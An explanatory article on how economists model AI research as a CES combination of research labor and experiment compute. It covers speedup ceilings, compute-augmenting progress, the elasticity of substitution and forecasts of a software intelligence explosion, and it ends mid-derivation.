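# Compute-augmenting progress and labor–compute substitution in models of AI research

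## How AI research is modelled as a mix of labor and compute

Economic models of AI research treat improvements in AI software as the output of two inputs, research labor and experiment compute. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data, code and anything else besides hardware that improves an AI system. Research labor (L) is the cognitive work of designing, coding, running and interpreting experiments, whether done by people or by AI systems. Experiment compute (K) is the computing power used to run them. Forecasters use these models because AI systems are doing a growing share of the labor, and a lab can add copies of an AI researcher much faster than anyone can build chips.

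How much faster could a lab's software improve if it suddenly had unlimited AI researchers but the same chips? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. If a workforce of millions could keep raising the pace of research, the result might be a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of software progress without additional hardware. The gain would be modest if most of the new researchers were waiting for experiments to finish.

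AI researchers disagree about how much abundant labor would speed up their work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times the labor. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace of progress, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Five interviews are too few to settle the number. Some of the researchers expected abundant labor to get far more out of each experiment, by stopping hopeless runs early or avoiding badly posed questions. Others doubted that small experiments could replace large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model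 on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2, so a lab testing only small models could have rejected it.

Labs also use compute for final training runs and inference, which the models keep separate from K. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Inference compute runs finished models, including the AI systems that do research, so it enters the formula through L. "The same chips" therefore strictly means the same chips for experiments, with the AI researchers running on other chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had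 grown 100-fold in six months.

### The formula

Economists have long used the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") to predict an economy's output from its labor and physical capital. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson applies it to AI research, with experiment compute in the place of capital:

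Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress. For convenience, K, L and Y are measured relative to their present values, so all three equal 1 today. These values satisfy the formula because γ + (1 − γ) = 1. Y = 10 means progress at ten times today's pace. Doubling both K and L doubles Y.

The compute weight γ lies between 0 and 1. Davidson describes it as the fraction of research tasks that compute performs. More precisely, starting from today's inputs, 1% more compute raises the pace of research by γ percent, and 1% more labor raises it by 1 − γ percent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes its costs, γ equals compute's share of the lab's spending, so it should be possible to infer γ from the lab's budget. Davidson sets γ at 0.5, which assumes that the same small percentage increase in either input would help equally today.

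The substitution parameter ρ fixes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the two convert directly:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a lab changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a cost-minimizing lab with σ = 2 raises its compute per researcher by 2%. A lab with σ = 0.5 raises it by only 0.5%, because extra chips are of little use without extra people.

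Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, distinguish three cases. A hundredfold increase in labor, with K = 1 and γ = 0.5, shows how much they differ.

- With σ below 1 (ρ negative), the inputs are complements, and the scarce one caps output. At ρ = −0.4, a hundred times the labor makes progress 3.9 times as fast.
- With σ equal to 1 (ρ = 0), the exponent 1/ρ has no value, but as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches Y = K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. A hundred times the labor gives ten times the pace, and another hundredfold gives another tenfold.
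- With σ above 1 (ρ between 0 and 1), the inputs are substitutes. At ρ = 0.5 the pace rises 30-fold, and labor alone could keep research going with no experiments at all.

The CES formula represents research labor as a single quantity, L, so it counts a smarter researcher as some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Cunningham and colleagues are also wary of committing to any particular formula, since nobody understands well how intelligence translates into research output. Participants in the debate still commonly use CES, largely because it lets them quantify concerns about bottlenecks.

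### The speedup ceiling

That number is the speedup ceiling, the fastest pace that unlimited labor could reach with compute held fixed. To derive it, take ρ below 0 and let L grow. A negative power of a growing number shrinks (at ρ = −0.5, for instance, L^ρ is 1/√L), so the labor term fades to nothing and only the compute term remains:

Y → [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) · K

The case ρ = −1 shows why a limit exists. The formula then reduces to Y = 1/(γ/K + (1 − γ)/L), which describes a project that spends a fraction γ of its time waiting for computers and the rest waiting for people. At γ = 0.5, infinitely many researchers would eliminate the wait for people but not the wait for computers. The project would finish in half the time, so output can at most double.

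The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches 0. The table shows Davidson's figures for γ = 0.5 and K = 1, along with the pace the same formula gives for the 900-fold increase in labor from the interviews.

| ρ | σ | Speedup ceiling | Pace with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 4.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 13 |
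| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 30 |

Much of the disagreement about automated research sits in the third column. Moving σ from 0.71 to 0.91, a difference that would be hard to detect in most economic data, takes the ceiling from 6 to about a thousand. The last column is much less sensitive, because a high ceiling is also a distant one: at ρ = −0.2, even 100,000 times the labor brings the pace only to about 20, still well short of 32. The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 corresponds to values of ρ from −1 to about −0.07, which covers almost everything from a severe bottleneck to hardly any. (The match is loose, since the interviewers let compute go on growing at its usual rate.)

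Davidson calls the weight γ less important for his purposes, but it also affects the ceiling, so a quoted ceiling means little unless γ is also given. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 when γ is one half, 2.8 when γ is two thirds, and 20 when γ is 0.3.

### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Davidson was answering the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* considers a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips improve their own algorithms, which lets the lab run more of them, and so on. If researcher effort is the only input, this loop looks about as likely as not to sustain itself. But research also needs data from experiments. As circumstantial evidence for this, Epoch AI notes that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and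 the fastest software progress, each at roughly three to four times a year. It concedes that this coincidence cannot show how strongly researcher effort and experiment compute complement each other, and that it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

One borrowed estimate comes from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a value this low would make a software-only singularity stall after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Davidson rounds the corresponding ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of 6. Without the rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5. By his account, other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

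Factories are a weak guide to research labs, and Davidson goes on to argue that AI research is less prone to bottlenecks than these figures imply. Epoch AI offers the comparison only as a reason for caution where direct evidence is lacking. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence mixed.

Davidson also could not tell where "less than an order of magnitude" came from. That figure cannot be derived from the ceiling alone, because a ceiling of 6 limits how fast software improves, whereas Epoch AI's claim is about how much it improves before the acceleration ends. Calculating that requires a second equation.

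### From research effort to better software

Let A be the level of AI software, for example the amount of capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe its growth with a law of motion, which adapts a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. F(K, L) is the CES expression from above, which here represents research effort, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponents φ and λ describe two ways in which research effort can become less effective.

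The first exponent, φ, describes whether ideas become easier or harder to find as software advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. At φ = 1, constant effort yields constant percentage growth. Below 1, the same effort buys less and less: at φ = 0, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Tadepalli gives examples of gains that a field can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, or correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. (He and Epoch AI write the exponent as 1 − β, so their β is 1 − φ.)

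The second, λ, is at most 1 and captures the losses from working in parallel, such as when two teams discover the same algorithm. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to double its pace. Reading Davidson's ceilings directly as speeds of software progress assumes λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on research effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on the pace of improvement.

Even a λ below 1 may overstate how much additional effort can speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that with any constant λ, enough effort can produce any pace of progress. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. Some steps in a training run must also wait for earlier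 ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner, so this kind of limit could constrain research even where compute is plentiful.

Epoch AI's figure can be derived from the law of motion in at least one way, which assumes that research effort jumps straight to its ceiling of 6 and stays there, as it must when K is fixed and ρ is negative. Software then improves quickly at first, but ideas get harder to find as A rises, and research effort cannot grow to compensate. Growth returns to today's rate once A has increased by a factor of 6^(λ/(1−φ)). Economists call the exponent the returns to research effort, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates it at about 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish, its best-documented case. The resulting improvement is 4.4-fold, less than an order of magnitude. But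 the result is sensitive to the exponent. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, which would give an improvement of between 9-fold and 30-fold. Epoch AI also warns that the model behind its own estimate attributes all progress to cognitive labor and leaves out experiments.

Forecasts that track several research skills at once show a similar flattening of gains. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements in automated coding help less and less as the modelled AI project runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Better research taste raises the value of each experiment.

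The ceilings in the table exclude such a gain because they hold ρ and the work done by each unit of compute constant. Research could change either one. Compute-augmenting progress raises a factor B that multiplies K in the formula, so the same chips do the work of a larger stock. An increase in substitutability raises ρ, and σ with it, so extra labor makes up for missing compute more easily.

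## Progress that stretches each unit of experiment compute

In the simplest case of compute-augmenting progress, a lab's staff find a way to run every experiment with half the computing. The lab owns no new hardware, but it can run twice as many experiments, as if its stock of experiment compute had doubled. K still measures the computing power itself, and the compute-augmenting factor B multiplies it inside the formula:

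Y = F(BK, L) = [γ(BK)^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

B is 1 today and would be 2 after such a discovery. The weight γ and the substitution parameter ρ do not change, so it is no easier than before to make up for a shortage of effective compute, BK, with extra labor.

With BK in place of K, the speedup ceiling for negative ρ becomes

Y → γ^(1/ρ) · B · K

The ceiling is proportional to B. At γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it is 5.7 with today's methods (B = 1), 11 at B = 2 and 57 at B = 10. But as long as σ is below 1, the ceiling is finite for any finite B.

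The gain is smaller below the ceiling. With today's labor and the same parameter values, doubling B speeds up research by only 38%, because labor is scarce too. With 100 times the labor, the gain is 80%, from a pace of 3.9 to 7.0. Compute-augmenting progress therefore helps a lab most when it has more researchers than it can supply with experiments, as it would if AI researchers were cheap. The formula is symmetric, as a commenter on Forethought's post points out. If B grew without limit and labor stayed fixed, research would hit a ceiling of (1 − γ)^(1/ρ) · L, which is again 5.7.

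### Where the gains come from

The most obvious source is an algorithm that lets a run reach the same quality with less compute. Davidson relies on this in the Forethought post, where doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a lab run twice as many experiments on models of a fixed capability. Individual discoveries can save very little. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms. It found changes that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. The same saving on experiments would raise a ceiling of 5.7 by about 0.06.

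But many small savings can add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on the same hardware. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the AI Futures Project's post, puts the total gain at about 25-fold in under two years, perhaps with some slowing. By that estimate, B rose about 25-fold for experiments of that kind, but it may have risen much less for AI research in general, since a trick that suits one small model may do little for a large one. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that AI software improves three- to fourfold a year. If all of that improvement reduced the compute that experiments need, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to between 17 and 23 within a year.

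Better judgment can raise B without reducing the compute needed to complete a run. Suppose a lab starts ten experiments that would take 100 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total, and eight are visibly failing after 20 hours. Stopping those eight at that point cuts the total to 360 hours for the same knowledge, so B rises to 2.8. Better selection has a similar effect: if one run in five is useful instead of one in ten, each useful result takes half as much compute. Both gains eventually run out, because a lab can't stop a bad run before it starts, and selection can't improve once every run is useful. After that, useful runs would have to become more informative for B to keep rising through better judgment.

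Forethought's post reports a survey that is relevant to how much difference judgment could make. Eight people working in AI research guessed what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was that progress would go six times as fast. That is a large effect for differences within the human range, but it is based on only eight guesses and covers every research skill, including some that save no compute.

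Judgment is also hard to separate from labor. A better rule for spotting failing runs raises B, since the same staff can apply it to every experiment. Hiring ten times as many people to watch the runs also saves compute, but those people are already part of L.

Reliable extrapolation from small runs is potentially the largest source of this progress. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicts what would happen at full size, a lab can test 1,000 ideas with the compute of one full-size run. In practice, it would want to check the most promising ideas at full size. If it checks the best five, it uses the equivalent of six full-size runs instead of 1,000, so B is about 170, and five-sixths of the compute goes to the checks. The screening also misses any idea that only works in large models, a risk that some of the interviewed researchers raised.

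Gains from different sources multiply. If runs cost half as much and each yields twice the information, B is 4.

### How B can fall

All of this assumes that experiments of a given size stay useful. They may not. As frontier models grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything about them, and then its compute buys fewer useful experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in an alternative version of their model. They replace experiment compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

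E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, also written K, and K_tra is the compute used to train frontier models. Their ratio is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. When research and training compute are equal, a lab that can only learn from full-size runs can do one experiment. If it can learn from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can do a thousand experiments.

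Since E = (x/K_tra) · K_res, putting E into the formula amounts to setting

B = x / K_tra

measured relative to its present value. If training runs become ten times as large and x stays the same, B falls to a tenth. Buying more chips may not be enough to compensate. A lab that quadruples its research compute while its training runs grow tenfold can run only 40% as many near-frontier experiments as before, and x would have to rise 2.5-fold just to keep the number steady.

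More compute-efficient algorithms also stop helping. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed to reach any given quality. The lab could now run twice as many experiments at the old quality, but it would use the same discovery in its next frontier model, which would raise the quality that experiments have to come near. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic advances leave the ratio K_res/K_tra unchanged for this reason. Better extrapolation can still raise B, through x, and so can better judgment, which would multiply E by a factor of its own. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, and explain that a constant x affects neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions for an intelligence explosion. A change in x would matter, for example if AI systems turned out to be better than people at extrapolating.

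A lab also has some control over E. If it shifts its chips from an even split between experiments and final training to three parts experiments and one part training, K_res rises by half, K_tra falls by half, and E triples, but the model it releases is smaller.

In his Forethought post, Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the real constraint. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. If research depended on them, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and in his view it has not. This is good evidence against a version with constant x and σ close to zero, where nothing can replace a missing experiment. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that near-frontier experiments are the constraint, because the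 number of researchers grew over the same decade and they may also have become better at learning from small runs, in which case x rose along with K_tra.

Even the present ratio is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu cite a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, enough for a third of one full-size run. The other estimate for that year, with 90% of compute going to experiments and 10% to training, implies nine full-size runs. The two estimates may well be based on different definitions of research and training. B depends only on how the ratio changes over time, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that the ratio stayed constant across companies and years.

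Neither version is likely to be right for all of AI research. A lab can keep comparing ways of cleaning its training text on small models for years, and for that work every gain in algorithmic efficiency raises B. Testing a method that works only on the most capable models requires an experiment near the frontier, which takes more compute with each generation. The B in the formula is an average over both kinds of work, so it can rise or fall as the mix changes.

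### Labor-augmenting and neutral progress

Better software also makes AI researchers more capable and cheaper to run. This progress is labor-augmenting, so it multiplies L. It is easy to confuse with compute-augmenting progress because both get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli, for instance, defines efficiency as the research output from each unit of the inference compute that runs AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same inference chips supply twice as much research labor, but the lab can't run any more experiments. He says explicitly that his model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues likewise write effective AI labor as inference compute multiplied by a power of the AI systems' capability.

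In the baseline version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the software level A multiplies the inference compute that runs AI researchers, but B, the multiplier on research compute, stays at 1 however good the software becomes. Davidson's objection that experiments can also come to need less compute implies that A should multiply research compute too. If it does, gains in B feed back into research, which affects whether progress can accelerate on fixed hardware. Some discoveries clearly augment both kinds of compute. When researchers corrected the balance between model size and training data, they could reach a given quality with less training compute, and the resulting models were smaller, so they also took less compute to run.

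Labor-augmenting progress cannot move the ceiling, which already assumes unlimited labor. It only brings a lab closer to it.

Progress can also multiply the whole formula, giving T · F(K, L). Economists call this neutral progress because it favors neither input. Multiplying both inputs by T multiplies output by T, so T · F(K, L) equals F(TK, TL), and neutral progress is the same as compute-augmenting and labor-augmenting progress of equal size combined. The table shows the pace of research after a doubling of each kind, at γ = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and K = 1.

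| What doubles | Pace with today's labor | Pace with 100 times the labor | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Output of each unit of labor | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| B (compute-augmenting) | 1.4 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| T (neutral) | 2 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

Neutral progress, T · F(K, L), and compute-augmenting progress, F(TK, L), have the same ceiling, because the extra labor that neutral progress supplies adds nothing once labor is unlimited. Below the ceiling, neutral progress always increases output more. The difference is large today and small with 100 times the labor, so a forecaster who confuses the two will mostly misjudge the early part of a speedup. A forecaster who confuses labor-augmenting with compute-augmenting progress will instead misjudge the later part. These two have the same effect with today's labor, because γ is one half, but later a lab with labor-augmenting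 progress is stuck below 5.7 while a lab with compute-augmenting progress is not.

At σ = 1, the three types of progress can't be distinguished by their form. The Cobb–Douglas function gives (BK)^γ · L^(1−γ), which equals B^γ · K^γ · L^(1−γ), so multiplying compute by B is equivalent to neutral progress of size B^γ. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is an example of this case. Labor in this model is L divided by the fraction of research that remains unautomated, so automating 99% of the work counts as having 100 times the labor. Because the model has no ceiling, that gain keeps its full proportional effect however scarce experiment compute becomes.

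### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model separates these effects more than most forecasts do. A commenter who had talked it through with members of the team summarized its equations under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Human programmers and AI systems first divide up coding tasks, which a CES formula with ρ = −2 combines into total coding labor. The tasks are strong complements, so one that AI cannot yet do holds back all the others. A further CES formula then combines coding labor with experiment compute into what the model calls experiment throughput. In the notation used here, with L standing for coding labor alone, it is

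X = [γ(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The median estimate of ρ in this formula is −0.155, or σ = 0.87, which makes labor and compute mild complements. The exponents represent diminishing returns to each input, so 100 times the coding labor counts as only ten times as much. The result, X, is multiplied by research taste, T, to give research effort, T · X, which drives software growth through a law of motion like Whitfill and Wu's.

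With unlimited coding labor, the modelers' 90% interval for the pace of research runs from 2.0 to 201. If γ were one half, those endpoints would correspond to ρ values of −1 and −0.13, which span nearly the whole range of economic estimates. According to the commenter, the parameters of the throughput formula come from people's estimates of what would happen with ten times the compute or with infinite labor, so the interval reflects informed people's uncertainty rather than any measurement. The interval also covers only coding labor, and a lab with unlimited AI researchers would presumably gain in taste too, which would raise the whole range.

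The model treats research taste as neutral progress. It gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so moving from the first level to the second would multiply a project's research effort by 3.7, however much coding labor it had. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one of the authors, Eli Lifland, raised his estimate of the multiplier to 4 after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. The commenter was skeptical of how the model extrapolates beyond the human range. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would find research ideas about 50 times as good, and nobody knows whether that is true.

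These equations have no separate B. Better software increases the amount of coding that AI systems can do and improves their research taste, but experiment compute enters only as a quantity of computing power. The commenter noticed this gap and suggested that a superhuman AI researcher might learn to run experiments with less compute, but he wasn't sure whether this would differ from adjusting research taste.

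In this model, doubling T and doubling B have different effects, even at the ceiling. Doubling T doubles research effort at any level of labor. Doubling B has the same effect as doubling K, which raises research effort by at most 57% because of the exponent of 0.65.

Whether a gain from better judgment belongs in T or B depends on what it saves. Avoiding a badly chosen experiment saves the programmers' work as well as the compute, so T is a reasonable place for that gain. Stopping an experiment early saves only compute, because the programmers have already written the code. Replacing a large run with a small one also saves only compute, so both of these gains belong in B. A forecaster who put all the gains into T would overstate how much they help while coding labor is still scarce.

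In another 2026 change to its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project made software improvements take effect only once the lab has trained a new AI model with them. This slows progress in the forecasts and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Improvements that reduce the compute needed for experiments should be delayed less, since a lab can use a more compute-efficient training method in its next experiment without waiting for a better AI researcher. The forecasting model still holds ρ fixed, although Lifland wrote in the AI Futures Project's original post that he expects a project with vast amounts of labor to turn to research that needs less compute.

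## Substituting labor for compute, and a change in how easily it can be done

A lab that turns to research needing less compute, as Lifland expects, substitutes labor for compute. It can do this without any change in σ, which measures how easily a lab can substitute one input for the other, because that ease can stay the same however much the lab substitutes. In this debate, "substitution" can mean using more labor in place of compute, a discovery that saves compute, or a change in how easily one input can replace the other. An isoquant, the curve of all labor and compute combinations that yield the same research output, helps distinguish these meanings.

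### Three changes on one diagram

Plot compute along the horizontal axis and labor up the vertical one, and draw the isoquant for today's pace, Y = 1. It passes through today's mix, K = L = 1, and rises to the left, since a lab with less compute needs more labor to keep up. At γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 it rises steeply. With half of today's compute the lab needs 2.6 times today's labor, and with a quarter it needs 29 times. Below 0.18 of today's compute, no amount of labor is enough. (That minimum is the reciprocal of the speedup ceiling of 5.7.)

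The simplest case is a movement along this curve. For example, a team asks three colleagues instead of one to review each planned experiment, so it catches more mistakes beforehand and needs fewer runs. The team spends more on labor and less on compute, but it has not discovered anything new, and σ is unchanged.

If someone finds a way to run every experiment with half the compute, B doubles and the whole curve shifts to the left, so at every level of labor, half as much compute gives the same pace.

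A change in σ changes how sharply the curve bends. For example, a lab might work out how to coordinate thousands of analysts on the records of finished runs, so that they can answer questions that would otherwise take new runs. This would make no difference with its present staff, who have no time for it, but with a hundred times the staff, the lab could skip many more runs than it could without the method. The new curve touches the old one at today's mix of labor and compute and rises less steeply to the left of that point. The table shows how much labor the lab would need to keep up today's pace in each case.

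| Isoquant for today's pace | Labor needed with half the compute | Labor needed with a quarter | Minimum compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's curve (ρ = −0.4) | 2.6 | 29 | 0.18 |
| Shifted curve (B = 2) | 1 | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Flatter curve (ρ = −0.2) | 2.2 | 6.9 | 0.03 |

An isoquant covers every method available to the lab, including those it currently has no use for. Hiring the analysts is therefore a movement along the curve if the lab's managers already knew how to coordinate thousands of them, but if the managers had to learn how, that learning changed the curve's shape.

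Over longer periods, it is harder to distinguish substituting labor for compute from a change in how easily it can be done. In Forethought's post, Davidson notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and borrows an explanation from Charles Jones. At first, firms cannot make good use of extra workers with the equipment they have, but later they invent processes that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize AI research in days or weeks. An economist who measured σ before and after the reorganization would find that it had risen, while one who measured it over the whole period would find a single, higher value.

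### What σ measures

The British economist John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in 1932 to measure how easily one input can replace another. Joan Robinson developed it independently a year later, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, adds that Hicks originally wanted to know how each input's share of income changes as the ratio of inputs changes. Abba Lerner tied the concept to the isoquant in 1933.

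The modern definition starts from the isoquant's slope. Let F_K be the extra output from a small additional unit of compute, and F_L the extra output from a unit of labor. Their ratio, F_K/F_L, is the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of labor a lab needs to make up for losing one unit of compute. Then, moving along an isoquant,

σ = d ln(L/K) / d ln(F_K/F_L)

σ is the percentage change in the ratio of labor to compute that goes with a 1% change in the marginal rate of substitution. A cost-minimizing lab chooses the mix at which this rate equals the price of compute divided by the wage, so defining σ in terms of prices gives the same number.

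For the CES function the rate works out as

F_K/F_L = [γ/(1 − γ)] · (L/K)^(1/σ)

At σ = 0.71, each time labor per unit of compute doubles, the lab needs 2.6 times as much labor to replace the next unit of compute. At σ = 2, it needs only 1.4 times as much. If σ were infinite, the labor needed to replace a unit of compute would never change, and the isoquant would be a straight line. At σ = 0, the isoquant is a right angle, and extra labor cannot replace any compute. Economists often describe σ as a measure of the isoquant's curvature, with a low σ meaning a sharp bend. This is slightly imprecise, because the curvature of a drawn line depends on the units on its axes and σ does not. Hicks and his colleague Roy Allen made this point in 1934, in a passage that Stern quotes.

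Hicks's own formula applies when doubling both inputs doubles output, as it does here:

σ = (F_K · F_L) / (Y · F_KL)

F_KL is the amount by which an extra unit of labor raises the value of an extra unit of compute. When σ is low, F_KL is large, so hiring researchers makes each chip much more valuable to the lab.

With two inputs and this doubling property, there is essentially one elasticity to measure. With three or more inputs there are several. Stern catalogues ten, and the same pair of inputs can be substitutes under some of them and complements under others. Anyone modeling human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute as separate inputs would therefore have to specify which elasticity they meant. Combining all research labor into L avoids this problem.

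### Why a comparison needs a baseline

At today's mix, K = L = 1, the CES formula gives Y = 1 whatever the value of ρ. The slope of the isoquant there is also the same for every ρ, because L/K is 1 and the marginal rate of substitution reduces to γ/(1 − γ). A change in σ therefore alters neither today's pace nor the benefit of slightly more labor or compute. Its effect comes in only at the next level of detail. With K = 1 and L not too far from 1,

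ln Y ≈ (1 − γ) · ln L + ½ · ρ · γ(1 − γ) · (ln L)²

The parameter ρ appears only in the squared term, which is tiny near the baseline and grows quickly with distance from it. In the exact formula with γ = 0.5, raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 increases the pace with twice the labor from 1.38 to 1.40, which would be very hard to notice. With 100 times the labor, the pace rises from 3.9 to 6.0. Davidson points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of the inputs varies only about twofold.

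In general, a higher σ raises output at every ratio of inputs except the baseline. This is a theorem by de La Grandville and Klump (2000), in *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, as restated by Irmen and Klump (2007) in *Factor Substitution, Income Distribution, and Growth in a Generalized Neoclassical Model*. It holds whether the ratio is above or below the baseline, so a lab with many chips and too few people would also gain from a higher σ.

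The theorem compares production functions that share a baseline. *The normalized CES production function*, a survey of the subject, defines normalization as fixing baseline values for the relevant variables. Writing K₀, L₀ and Y₀ for those values, the normalized CES function is

Y/Y₀ = [γ(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − γ)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Measuring every quantity relative to its present value, as Davidson does, amounts to choosing today as the baseline.

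Without a baseline, even γ has no clear meaning. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold for each month of skilled labor and spends the same amount on both. At ρ = −1, the weight on gold is 100/101 if the goldsmith measures gold in grams, and 1/10,001 in tonnes. In the normalized function, it is one half in either unit. A forecaster who put raw numbers of chips and researchers into the formula would have the same problem. For a lab with 100 chips per researcher and γ = 0.5, raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 would seem to speed up today's research by 53%, purely because of the units.

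The choice of baseline also matters when σ changes partway through a speedup. At ρ = −0.4, a lab with 100 times today's labor works at 3.9 times today's pace. If ρ then rises to −0.2 and today's mix is the baseline, the pace jumps to 6.0 and the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 32. But the lab's new methods might only help it absorb labor beyond what it already has. In that case, the old and new curves should touch at the mix the lab has when ρ rises, where 1% more compute raises the pace by 0.86%. The pace then stays at 3.9 for the moment, and the ceiling rises only to 8.2. Which case applies depends on what the lab has learned. A forecast that lets σ rise over time has to state the mix at which it rises, or its ceiling could be off by a factor of four.

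A constant σ along each curve is an assumption. Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, generalize the normalized CES function so that σ can vary with the marginal rate of substitution, among other things. In such a model, a lab could find labor easier or harder to substitute for compute as it hired more people, even if its methods stayed the same.

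### What happens when σ reaches 1

When σ is below 1, the lab needs some minimum amount of compute to keep up today's pace, however much labor it has. With γ at one half, the minimum is 18% of today's compute at ρ = −0.4, 3% at ρ = −0.2 and 0.1% at ρ = −0.1. At σ = 1, the lab still needs some compute, but any amount will do if it has enough labor. When σ is above 1, as Stern notes, the isoquant meets the axes and neither input is essential. At ρ = 0.5, a lab with four times today's labor could match today's pace with no compute for experiments.

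A single change that brought σ to 1 would also remove the speedup ceiling permanently, whereas a finite B only multiplies it. If B kept growing forever, it would keep raising the ceiling, but that would take an endless series of discoveries.

In practice, little changes as σ crosses 1. At ρ = −0.01 the ceiling is about 10^30, and 100 times the labor makes research 9.7 times as fast, compared with 10 times at ρ = 0. For any amount of labor a lab might have, how far σ is from 1 matters much more than whether it differs from 1 at all. σ could be far from 1 in either direction, since one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is well above 1 and the other is close to zero.

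### When labor takes over tasks from compute

The compute weight γ is harder to classify. Labs often use test runs to find out whether a change to a neural network will make its training unstable. If AI researchers learned to predict this from the code alone, labor would have replaced compute in that task. Even then, σ, which measures how easily labor can be substituted for compute, may not have changed.

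Part of the reason is algebraic. Since

γK^ρ = (γ^(1/ρ) · K)^ρ

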